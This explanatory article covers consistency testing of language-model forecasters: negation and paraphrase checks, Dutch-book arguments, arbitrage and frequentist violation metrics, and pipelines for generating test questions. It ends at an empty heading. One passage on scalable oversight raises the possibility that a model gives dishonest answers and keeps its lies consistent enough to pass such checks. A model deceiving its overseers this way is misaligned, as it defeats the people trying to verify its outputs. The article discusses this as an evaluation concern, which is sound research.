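# Logical consistency tests for language-model probability forecasts: negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and Bayes' rule

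## Why related forecasts can be tested before the outcome is known

A logical consistency test checks whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone asks a language model in early 2024 how likely the Democratic Party is to win that year's US presidential election, then separately asks the same about the Republican Party, and the model answers 60% both times. The two parties cannot both win, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, and at least one of the answers is too high. The test shows this months before the vote, though nobody can yet say which answer is too high.

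The election example comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). That study and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) founded this line of testing. In this field, a "forecaster" is the whole system that turns a question into a probability, including the model, its prompt, its tools and any averaging over repeated answers. The two 60% answers clash only if they come from one forecaster with the same information both times. If a candidate withdrew between the two questions, both answers may be reasonable. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews would also keep the prompt's assigned role the same, since it is unclear why a model's answers in two different roles should agree.

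### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

A forecast can't be scored until its question is resolved, meaning that someone settles it as yes or no at a stated date and by stated criteria. Even then, a single probability is hard to score, because a forecast of 60% for something that then happens is neither right nor wrong. The usual scores are therefore averages over many questions. The best known, the Brier score, goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

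The Republican candidate won in 2024, so the model in the example scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 on the Democratic question and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 on the Republican one, an average of 0.26. If the Democrat had won, the two scores would have swapped and the average would have been the same. A forecaster who said 50% for each party would have averaged 0.25 in either case. If a third party had won, which was unlikely, the forecaster would still have averaged 0.25 and the model 0.36. The two 60% forecasts therefore score worse than two 50% forecasts whoever wins, and in this sense at least one of the model's answers is wrong regardless of the result.

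A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration is measured over a whole pool of forecasts, where an overestimate in one place can cancel an underestimate in another, so a calibrated forecaster may still contradict itself on a particular election. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If a list pairs every question with its opposite ("Will it happen?" and "Will it not happen?"), exactly half of the questions resolve yes, so a forecaster who answers 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.25, which Paleka and colleagues treat as random guessing.

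A set of forecasts is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them, meaning that 100% can be spread over the possible outcomes in a way that reproduces every answer. A tester can check coherence before the outcome is known because it only requires comparing forecasts with each other, whereas accuracy and calibration require comparing them with what happened. However, coherence is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gave a third party a 99% chance of winning the 2024 election, and everyone else combined 1%, would be coherent. Andrews says that models could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and aims. Whether coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate is an empirical question, and the correlations that Paleka and colleagues found vary considerably between types of check.

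### From related questions to related forecasts

Each consistency check is an if-then statement about a question tuple, a set of logically related questions that a tester puts to the same forecaster. In the notation of Paleka and colleagues, with F for the forecaster and x₁ to xₙ for the questions:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ))

In a consistency check, if the questions satisfy a relation R, the forecasts must satisfy a relation S. For a question and its opposite, R is "x₂ is the negation of x₁" and S is "F(x₁) + F(x₂) = 1", where F(x) is the probability the model gives to x. Other checks require the forecasts to satisfy an inequality. Three years before the 2026 football World Cup, Fluri and colleagues imagined a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning it. That model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team has to do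 so to win the cup.

Logical relations between events also constrain their probabilities. An event can be scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. However the tournament goes, the score for "Argentina wins" is never larger than the score for "Argentina survives the group stage". A probability is a weighted average of these scores over all the ways the tournament might go, so the probability that Argentina wins cannot be larger than the probability that it survives the group stage. In the election example, the two parties' scores add up to at most 1 in every outcome, so their probabilities do too. A tester can apply the check without knowing anything about football or politics, because the wording of the two questions shows how they relate.

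A violation, meaning a failed check, therefore shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a pass shows very little. Fluri and colleagues note that one counterexample is enough to show inconsistency, while proving that a model is consistent on every possible input is infeasible for most properties. The forecaster that always answers 50%, for example, passes the negation check, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and passes any test of whether rewording a question changes the answer. But it fails a test that includes a conditional question, because it gives A a 50% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 50% chance, when multiplying the first two gives 25%.

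Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but many programs have none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It reports that the shortest route from point c to point a has length 34, which would be hard to verify in a large network. But if links run both ways, the route from a to c must also have length 34, and because the reported route passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Running the program on these related routes exposes the bug in it without the tester ever learning the true distance. They also note that when an automatic checker rejects an output,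 the output is definitely incorrect, but an output it accepts may still be wrong.

Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They move it from problems where the right answer is hard to obtain to problems where no human can supply it.

The software literature also warns that a violation proves an error only if R is true of the questions, which is easy to get wrong in natural language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni applied 36 such relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on language tasks such as sentiment analysis. They checked 937 of the violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that a paraphrase may unintentionally change the meaning, and that two different outputs may both be acceptable.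 Forecasts largely avoid the second problem, because numbers are easier to compare than prose, but they still face the first. If the "opposite" of a question leaves out a case, such as a postponed election, a coherent forecaster can still fail the check.

### Bets that lose however the event turns out

An older way to show what is wrong with the two 60% forecasts is to treat each probability as a price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A trader sells the forecaster a Democratic ticket and a Republican ticket for $0.60 each, taking in $1.20. If either party wins, the trader pays out $1 and keeps $0.20. If a third party wins, the trader keeps all $1.20. This method leads to a theorem that covers all the checks.

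A set of bets like this, made at the forecaster's own probabilities and losing the forecaster money in every outcome, is called a Dutch book. One can also be made when the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to less than 100%. If a model gave 40% to each, the trader would buy both tickets for $0.80 and collect $1.00. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which both probabilities are 51% and the sure loss is two cents. Smaller contradictions lead to smaller losses, and one way to measure the size of a violation starts from the trader's guaranteed profit.

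In *La prévision* (1937), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of forecasts admits no Dutch book exactly when it fits some probability distribution. The easier direction to prove is that forecasts that fit a distribution admit no Dutch book. The price of every ticket then equals its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of bets breaks even on average and therefore cannot lose in every outcome.

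Conversely, every incoherent set of forecasts exposes the forecaster to a Dutch book, which we can show with geometry. We can plot the two election forecasts as a point, with the Democratic probability on one axis and the Republican probability on the other. The possible outcomes are (1, 0) if the Democrat wins, (0, 1) if the Republican wins, and (0, 0) if a third party wins. The weighted averages of these three points form a triangle that contains exactly the coherent pairs of forecasts. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies outside it because its two numbers add up to more than 1. A straight line can always separate such a region from a point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to the line gives the stakes of the winning bets. Here the stakes on the two parties are equal, which gives the $1.20 trade. With more questions, the triangle becomes a solid in more dimensions, and the same argument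 applies.

The theorem shows that the consistency checks all follow from a single requirement, rather than from someone's opinions about how probabilities should behave. The argument doesn't assume that a language model gambles or cares about losing. The tickets are a bookkeeping device, and the Brier calculation above leads to the same conclusion about the two 60s without any betting.

The theorem also implies a complete test. Andrews proposes listing every possible combination of outcomes for a set of events and having a computer search for the Dutch book with the largest guaranteed profit. If that profit is zero, the answers are coherent, and no other test of the same answers can show otherwise. But the list doubles with each logically independent yes-or-no event, so ten events have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. Testing small tuples of questions keeps the list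 short but misses contradictions that only appear across many questions.

### Distant questions and judges weaker than the model

A forecast about next month's election can be checked by waiting for the result. Paleka and colleagues are concerned with questions that matter for long-range decisions but resolve years ahead, too late to help anyone choose a forecaster. Their December 2024 study includes a set of questions that resolve by 2028. Testing on past events avoids the wait but has two weaknesses. Unless the tester knows what was in the model's training data, the model may have memorized the outcome it appears to forecast. Some kinds of question also lack suitable past events. For example, there was little to test pandemic forecasters on before 2020.

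Fluri and colleagues are motivated by what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models when the truth is hard or impossible for people to obtain, for example because the model is better at the task than they are. If a model forecasts better than anyone available to judge it, a judge's disagreement is only weak evidence against the model. A contradiction between two of the model's own answers does show an error, and a judge can recognise it without any skill at forecasting.

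They tested chess engines because, when they wrote, the clearest cases of superhuman skill were in games. Leela Chess Zero plays far above human level and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the 200,000 such positions they tested. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues found that similar discrepancies in another engine, Stockfish, fade as it searches deeper. They trace most of these discrepancies to the order in which the search examines moves, which they consider a feature of the search rather than a bug.

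That qualification is fair, but it concerns what causes a violation and how much the violation matters in play. If two equivalent positions receive different ratings, at least one rating is still wrong.

The argument for using these tests in oversight is weaker when a model passes them. Fluri and colleagues say that future models should not be trusted absolutely just because they pass simple checks. They also hope that consistency tests might one day expose a model that gives dishonest answers, assuming that consistency is easier when telling the truth. This seems plausible for a model that lies clumsily, but less so for one that can keep its false answers consistent across every question a tester asks.

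The framework as it stands does not fit forecasts that change what they predict. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure. The honest answer is then a probability that remains correct after people have heard it. One question may have several such probabilities, so two answers could disagree and both be defensible.

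## Writing the related questions and collecting the forecasts

Testing a forecaster for consistency requires hundreds of questions in ordinary language whose logical relations are beyond doubt. Paleka and colleagues automated most of this work. Their pipeline starts with the original forecasting questions, called base questions. A language model writes related questions from them, and further model calls remove any sets of related questions (tuples) that look faulty. The forecaster then answers each question separately, and a program scores how consistent the answers are.

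### Where the base questions come from

Each question has a title, a body that sets out the resolution criteria, and a resolution date. The forecaster sees all three but does not see any human forecasts.

Some of the base questions come from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites. The team collected more than 500 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked whether each one had precise criteria, a body that matched its title, and a real event as its subject, and 242 passed.

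A larger set comes from news articles published in July and August 2024. GPT-4o turned events from the articles into questions that someone might have asked beforehand. Most events in the news have already happened, so most of these questions resolve yes, and a forecaster could do well by leaning towards yes. To counter this, GPT-4o wrote variants that changed a company or a place, which expanded the set from 221 questions to 4,763. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade for 1.5 million vehicles in China became one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up what had happened, and the team dropped any questions that remained unsettled. That left 2,621, of which the team used 1,000 to compare consistency with accuracy.

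GPT-4o wrote the study's questions that resolve by 2028 from six sample questions and topic tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA".

### One question through the pipeline

Paleka and colleagues illustrate their data format with a Metaculus question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. According to its body text, the question resolves yes if SpaceX lands at least one living human there by December 31, 2030, confirms the landing, and releases a record of at least one excursion on the surface. They do not show how the later steps would process this question, but that is easy to work out.

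For the negation check, GPT-4o would write a question such as "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars by the end of 2030?" The question's body has to make it resolve yes whenever the original resolves no, including if people land but nobody leaves the spacecraft. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps every criterion. The consequence check needs a question that must resolve yes whenever the original does, such as the same question without the requirement for a surface excursion.

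Most of the other checks combine two base questions. A natural partner is another question from the same paper, on whether Russian astronauts will land on the Moon and return safely before 2030. GPT-4o first scores each possible pair from 0 to 10 for whether anyone would have a reason to ask about the two events together. Its instructions give a Trump victory and fast US economic growth as a sensible pair, and a Trump victory and a new deadlift record as a pointless one. The team used GPT-4o to score 2,000 pairs and kept the 200 highest-scoring for each check. They wanted to avoid questions unlike anything people normally ask, but the filter is not very strict. One of their sample tuples includes a question on whether the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026.

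If the Mars and Moon questions pass, GPT-4o writes the combinations. For "or", the instructions recommend the form "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?", because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between them. The body of the combined question must keep every detail of both sets of criteria, since the forecaster won't see the original questions alongside it. The program sets the resolution date to the later of the two. A conditional question might read "Given that Russian astronauts land on the Moon before 2030, will SpaceX land people on Mars by the end of 2030?" This question is void if the Moon landing does not happen.

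Another call to GPT-4o then checks whether each tuple has the intended relation. The instructions for the consequence check include an example of a mistaken inference that is easy to make. Even if at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it doesn't follow that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents, because that conclusion depends on a guess about the size of the world's population. In a valid example, the second question lowers the threshold for an epidemic from 15 to 10 infections per 100,000 people, and any outbreak that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

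A simpler design would paste in the two original questions unchanged and state how to combine them, so that no criterion could go missing. Paleka and colleagues decided against it, partly because models might treat such an unnatural format differently from an ordinary question.

### The ten checks

The table lists the conditions that the forecasts must satisfy, where F(P) is the forecast for question P.

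| Type | Check | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Equality | Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q are equivalent |
| Equality | AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| Equality | But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Bound | Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| Bound | And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Bound | Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
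| Conditional | Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Conditional | CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Conditional | ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

The equalities compare equivalent or opposite events, or count the same outcomes in two ways. In AndOr, for instance, adding F(P) and F(Q) double-counts the cases where both events happen, and so does the right-hand side.

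The bounds come from implication, as with Argentina and the group stage. "P and Q" cannot be more likely than P. It also has a minimum when the chances of P and Q add up to more than 100%, because the two events must then overlap. If P has an 80% chance and Q has a 70% chance, the total is 150%, so the chance of both is at least 50%.

The conditional check Cond tests the ordinary multiplication rule, and CondCond extends it to three events. ExpEvidence requires the forecast for P to be the average of the forecasts for P if Q happens and if Q does not, weighted by the probability of each case.

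Some of these checks are stricter than others. If a forecaster gives P and Q 50% each, any answer from 0% to 50% for "P and Q" passes the And check, but only 50% for "not P" passes the Negation check. A lower failure rate on And is therefore not evidence that a model handles "and" better than "not".

### The forecasters in the two founding studies

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1. Most models answered 5,000 tuples in total, 500 for each check, with 200 of each 500 built from the forecasting websites and 300 from the news questions. o1-preview answered only 50 per check because of its cost.

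The 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues was smaller and relied more on manual work. The team turned 380 questions into 1,220 variants: 175 pairs of opposites, 104 questions in four wordings each, 50 questions about a quantity, each posed for five different years, and 51 sets of four questions for Bayes' rule. The negation and paraphrase questions came from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions. The team left out negation questions that resolved before 2025, in case the models' training data included the answers.

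The team tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Each prompt included one worked example. For probabilities, the example listed reasons for and against China's carbon dioxide emissions peaking before 2030, then gave 0.9 as the answer. The team asked every question three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, where a higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random. They used the median answer as the forecast, so one odd answer could not cause a violation by itself.

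### Asking the questions together or apart

In both studies, the model normally answered each question without seeing the related ones. This turns out to matter a great deal.

The best evidence comes from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, in which Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. Combining these ranges in every possible way gives 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They then measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed Dutch-book profit, as Andrews had proposed.

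Most of the detailed tests used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. When each question was asked in a separate session, the guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. In one particularly incoherent case, the model assigned a probability of 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise. These sum to 78.33%, but it assigned 81.67% to the event that one or the other would happen.

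When Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its opposite in the same query, the incoherence fell. Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced it almost to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. But when they paired events where neither contained the other, the answers were less coherent than when they asked about each event separately.

Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2023. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer the two together, the share of pairs whose probabilities missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%.

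The likely explanation is that a model that sees all the questions can adjust its numbers until they add up, whether or not it would give the same numbers if asked each question alone. That skill is useful, but it is a weaker result than agreement between separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions as their baseline because most users ask one question at a time. Their grouping test covers one model and one subject, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

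### Readouts, reasoning and search

A readout is the method a tester uses to get a probability from a model. The tester can have the model write a number, look up the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word, or ask for a yes or no many times and count the answers. Both founding studies used written numbers.

The readout, meaning how the probability is obtained from the model, can change the result even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on judgements about texts, such as whether one statement contradicts another. The model was asked whether a label applied and then whether it did not, and the two probabilities should have added up to 1. The sums were off by 0.293 on average with next-word probabilities and by 0.122 with written ones. The next-word sums were mostly too low, while the written sums tended to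 be slightly too high. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both a statement and its negation under the next-word readout. The exact figures may not carry over to forecasts, because the test used judgements about texts and the model answered without extended reasoning. Still, the results show that a violation can come from the readout as well as from what the model has learned about the world.

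Whether the model reasons before answering also affects the result. Paleka and colleagues used one prompt that allowed only a number and another that asked for detailed reasoning first. They had GPT-4o-mini extract the number from the reasoned answers afterwards, because they worried that forcing a strict output format would make the reasoning worse. Reasoning might improve each forecast, but it can also lead the model to consider different things for two related questions. It did not guarantee coherence. On the news questions, o1-mini, which reasons at length, had an average violation score about twice that of GPT-4o-mini answering with only a number, though the models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

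Small changes to a prompt also affect coherence, even when every question in the tuple gets the same change. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions, its answers became much less coherent. When they supplied the counts themselves, coherence improved. Adding a note from the user saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" produced one of the largest increases in incoherence. If such a note pulls the answers for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, their sum will rise above 100%.

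A forecaster with search tools may look up "SpaceX Mars landing" for one question and "SpaceX Mars failure" for its opposite, read different articles, and give inconsistent forecasts that are each reasonable given what it read. The inconsistency still matters to the system's users, but it may come from the search rather than the model's judgement. A tester can separate the two causes by saving one set of articles and supplying it with every question in the tuple. Paleka and colleagues did not test forecasters with search because the system they wanted to use depended on a news service that was no longer available.

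Giving the model the same articles for every related question would not remove every consistency violation. When Andrews and Sarkar named the company and added the same news headline to every question about a stock, the answers became less coherent than when the questions gave only the stock's returns.

### When the tuple is wrong

The Mars question contains the kind of mistake that makes a tuple invalid. Its title says "before 2030", but its body allows a landing until the end of 2030, a year later. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives a 10% chance to a landing by the end of 2030 and a 4% chance to one before 2030 begins. If the original question uses the later deadline and its "negation" uses the earlier one, the forecaster will answer 10% and 96%. These add up to 106%, so the forecaster fails the check because it read the dates correctly, while one that ignores the dates and answers 10%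 and 90% passes.

Omitting a criterion from the negation can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose the same forecaster gives a further 2% chance that people land alive but never go out onto the surface. If the negation asks only whether nobody will land alive, the answer should be 88%, and the two forecasts add up to 98%. The forecaster is consistent in both cases.

Such mistakes can be hard to spot. One of Fluri and colleagues' examples has four versions of a question about armed conflict between the United States and China. Three ask whether at least 100 people will die, but the fourth asks about at least 100 "casualties", which in military usage includes the wounded, so a forecaster has good reason to give it a higher probability. The team had checked their paraphrases by hand but warned that some faulty ones might remain.

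Paleka and colleagues relied more on automatic checks. They reviewed base questions while developing the pipeline and used their comments to improve its prompts, but GPT-4o did the final filtering. Since GPT-4o also wrote the tuples, it could misread a criterion the same way when writing a tuple and when checking it. The researchers estimate that fewer than 5% of the outcomes for the news questions are wrong, but they don't estimate an error rate for the tuples.

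Manual review becomes more important as forecasters improve. If 30 of 1,000 tuples are faulty and each produces a violation, they make up 7.5% of the failures for a forecaster that fails 400 tuples, but half for a better one that fails only 60. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the passes, because a forecaster can pass a faulty tuple by misreading it.

Another solution is to choose events whose logical relations are known from the start. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events are all combinations of the same four ranges, so no model has to write a negation and nobody has to check one. This works well for stock returns, but few of the events that people want forecasts about can be divided this way. A question about a Mars landing, for example, includes conditions about survival, confirmation and surface excursions, and every related question has to repeat them all.

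## Measuring the size of a violation

The simplest measure of a failed negation check is the gap between the sum of the two forecasts and 1. A forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% misses by 0.1, and so does one that gives them 89% and 1%. The second contradiction looks worse, though. The first forecaster's answers imply a 50% and a 60% chance that the event won't happen, while the second's imply 11% and 1%. Insurance against the event not happening would cost eleven times as much if it were priced at 11% rather than 1%.

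Paleka and colleagues say that treating these two pairs equally is counter-intuitive in many applications. They also wanted scores that could be added up across different checks, whereas Fluri and colleagues had used a separate ad-hoc measure for each one. They proposed two replacements, the arbitrage metric and the frequentist metric. Andrews and Sarkar use a third measure, which covers any set of related questions at once but again treats the two pairs alike.

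### Profit against a market maker that moves its prices

If a forecaster's ticket prices never changed, a trader could repeat a winning set of bets forever and earn an unlimited sum from even the smallest contradiction. The profit would then show that the forecasts clash but not by how much. The arbitrage metric solves this by having the prices move as the trader trades. It treats the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a design that Paleka and colleagues take from the economist Robin Hanson. A trader who moves the price of a question from p₀ to p earns, in dollars:

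- ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens
- ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not

For example, a trader who moves a price from 50% to 60% earns about 18 cents if the event happens and loses about 22 cents if it doesn't.

Take the pair with 50% for P and 60% for "not P". The second forecast implies a 40% chance of P, so the forecaster is in effect quoting two prices for P, 0.5 and 0.4. The trader moves both to a common price p, which gives a total profit of:

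- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) if P happens
- ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if it does not

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second. The trader can only count on the smaller of the two, so the best price is the one that makes them equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

2 ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.5/0.5) + ln(0.4/0.6)

The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. The best price is therefore the mean of the two quoted prices on the log-odds scale. Here it is 44.9%, and the trader makes about one cent whether or not P happens. The same steps with any two forecasts give the general formula for the guaranteed profit V:

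V = −2 ln( √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) )

The pair with 89% and 1% implies chances of 89% and 99% for P, or odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. The best common price is 96.6%, and the guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times the first pair's 0.010.

The same method applies to two wordings of the same question, except that both forecasts are already prices for P. In an example from the study, a forecaster gives 70% to one wording and 40% to the other. Any common price between 52.9% and 57.6% guarantees the trader a profit, and the guaranteed profit is largest at 55.5%, where it is 9.5 cents.

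The metric also measures an improvement in forecast score. A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The trader's profit equals the improvement in this score. A V of 0.057 therefore means that some coherent pair of forecasts would have scored 0.057 better in total, whatever the outcome.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, start from geometry instead and measure incoherence as the distance from a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the one that corresponds to the logarithmic score, it equals V for a negation pair. They also derive an approximation for small gaps, which can be written as:

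V ≈ gap² / (4m(1 − m))

Here m is the midpoint between the two implied chances of P. The gap is squared, so at the same midpoint, a gap ten times as large gives a score a hundred times as large. Forecasts of 50% and 51% score about 0.0001. The denominator is 1 when m is 50% and shrinks towards 0 as m approaches 0% or 100%, so the same gap scores higher there. For the 89% and 1% pair, the approximation gives 0.044. The exact value is higher because a ten-point gap is not small this close to 100%.

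### The pass mark and larger sets of questions

Some tolerance is necessary because forecasters rarely give the same answer twice. As Paleka and colleagues point out, nobody would discard an election model because it gave a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving the Democrats and Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold.

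With this threshold, forecasts of 50% and 60% barely fail, while 50% and 59% pass with a score of 0.008. The threshold allows less error near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 3% and 92% add up to only five points less than 100% but fail with a score of 0.013.

Negation, paraphrase and the basic conditional check have exact formulas. The algebra for the other checks is unwieldy, so the team's program finds the best prices step by step. It starts from the forecaster's prices and lists every combination of outcomes that the questions allow. In each combination, raising a question's price p slightly adds profit at a rate of 1/p if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 1/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Changing the price of a void conditional question doesn't affect profit. The program then moves all the prices together in proportions that raise the profit equally in every combination, and stops when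 no such move remains.

The negation pair shows why this leads to coherent prices. With prices p₁ for P and p₂ for "not P", the rates are:

| Outcome | Raising p₁ | Raising p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P happens | 1/p₁ | −1/(1 − p₂) |
| P does not happen | −1/(1 − p₁) | 1/p₂ |

The program can compute its next move as long as the determinant of this table is nonzero. The determinant is 1/(p₁p₂) − 1/((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)), which is zero exactly when p₁ + p₂ = 1. For the pair that starts at 50% and 60%, the prices fall to 44.9% and 55.1% and stop there.

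### Measuring a violation against random scatter

The frequentist metric compares a violation with the scatter that a coherent forecaster might produce by chance. This hypothetical forecaster has a perfectly coherent model of the world but can use it only by running simulations. For each question, it simulates the future n times and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. If the event's true probability is T, that share has a mean of T and a variance of T(1 − T)/n.

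This forecaster runs a fresh set of simulations for "not P", so the errors in its two answers are independent and their variances add up. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Paleka and colleagues substitute the forecasts themselves. The resulting score for negation is:

v = |F(P) + F(not P) − 1| / √( F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(not P)(1 − F(not P)) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are exactly 0 or 1. For 50% and 60%, the score is 0.1/√0.491, or about 0.14. For 89% and 1%, it is 0.1/√0.109, or about 0.30. Both sums are 10 percentage points away from 100%, but the second pair scores higher because random variation is much smaller near 0 and 1, which makes its gap harder to attribute to chance.

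Dividing the score by σ = 1/√n converts it to a number of standard deviations. The team set σ to 0.05, which corresponds to n = 400 simulations per question. They count a violation when the score exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, because a normally distributed error stays within that range 99% of the time. The threshold is therefore 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. Both pairs fail, at about 2.9 and 6.1 standard deviations.

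Setting σ to 0.05 assumes that a forecaster's answers vary by about 2.5 percentage points around a true probability of 50%, and by about half a point around 1%. The team chose this value to bring the threshold close to that of the arbitrage metric, and did not estimate it from any of the forecasters they tested. The 99% is therefore not the actual rate at which the test avoids false alarms. A forecaster whose answers swing by ten points from run to run would often fail even if they had no lasting contradiction, and one that always repeats its answers could pass despite a small, permanent contradiction.

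The assumption of independent errors matters too. If the imaginary forecaster used the same 400 simulations for both questions, its two answers would always add up to 1.

The other checks also divide the difference between the two sides of the condition by its expected scatter. For the checks that require an inequality, the score is zero if the inequality holds. If it fails, the team scores the shortfall as they would a failed equality.

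For small negation gaps, v² is close to 2V, so the two metrics rank pairs in almost the same order. They also give similar failure rates. On questions from the forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks under the arbitrage threshold and 61% under the frequentist one. The metrics agree less on some other checks. On the But check, which splits "P or Q" into P and "Q but not P", the rates were 60% and 79%. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it.

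### The largest guaranteed profit from a whole set

Andrews and Sarkar instead keep the prices fixed and limit the size of the bets. Their measure is the Dutch-book profit, which Andrews proposed. It starts from a list of states, which are the most detailed outcomes that the questions distinguish. Questions about which of four ranges a stock's return will fall in have four states.

The trader chooses a stake bᵢ for each event Eᵢ, where a positive stake means buying tickets and a negative one means selling them. The stake is the amount the ticket pays out, so a stake of $1 on an event at 40% costs 40 cents. The profit in a given state is the sum over all the events of:

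bᵢ × (1 if Eᵢ happens in that state, otherwise 0, minus F(Eᵢ))

The trader chooses stakes whose sizes add up to at most $1, so as to maximize the profit in the worst state. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve exactly.

For example, given the incoherent GPT-OSS-120B forecasts described earlier, the trader buys a third of a ticket on a small fall at 40.00% and a third of a ticket on a small rise at 38.33%, and sells a third of a ticket that pays if either happens at 81.67%. The purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22 cents. The tickets bought pay out exactly as much as the ticket sold in every state, so the trader keeps about 1.1 cents.

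This profit also equals the smallest distance ε such that the forecasts can be made coherent without moving any of them by more than ε. To see that the profit cannot exceed ε, suppose a coherent set of forecasts lies within ε of the forecaster's own. Bets at the coherent prices break even on average, and each dollar of stake gains at most ε from the difference in price, so the trader cannot guarantee more than ε in total. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the trader can always guarantee the smallest such ε. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof and credits the result to earlier work on measuring incoherence.

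For a negation pair, the trader puts half of the stake on each question and earns half of the gap. The profit is 5 cents both for forecasts of 50% and 60% and for forecasts of 89% and 1%. The linear program therefore has the same fault that Paleka and colleagues found in the plain gap. How much this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. An error of ten points costs the same anywhere on the scale if someone uses the forecasts to place bets of a fixed size, but for an insurer pricing cover against a rare disaster, confusing 1% with 11% is much worse than confusing 50% with 60%.

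### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

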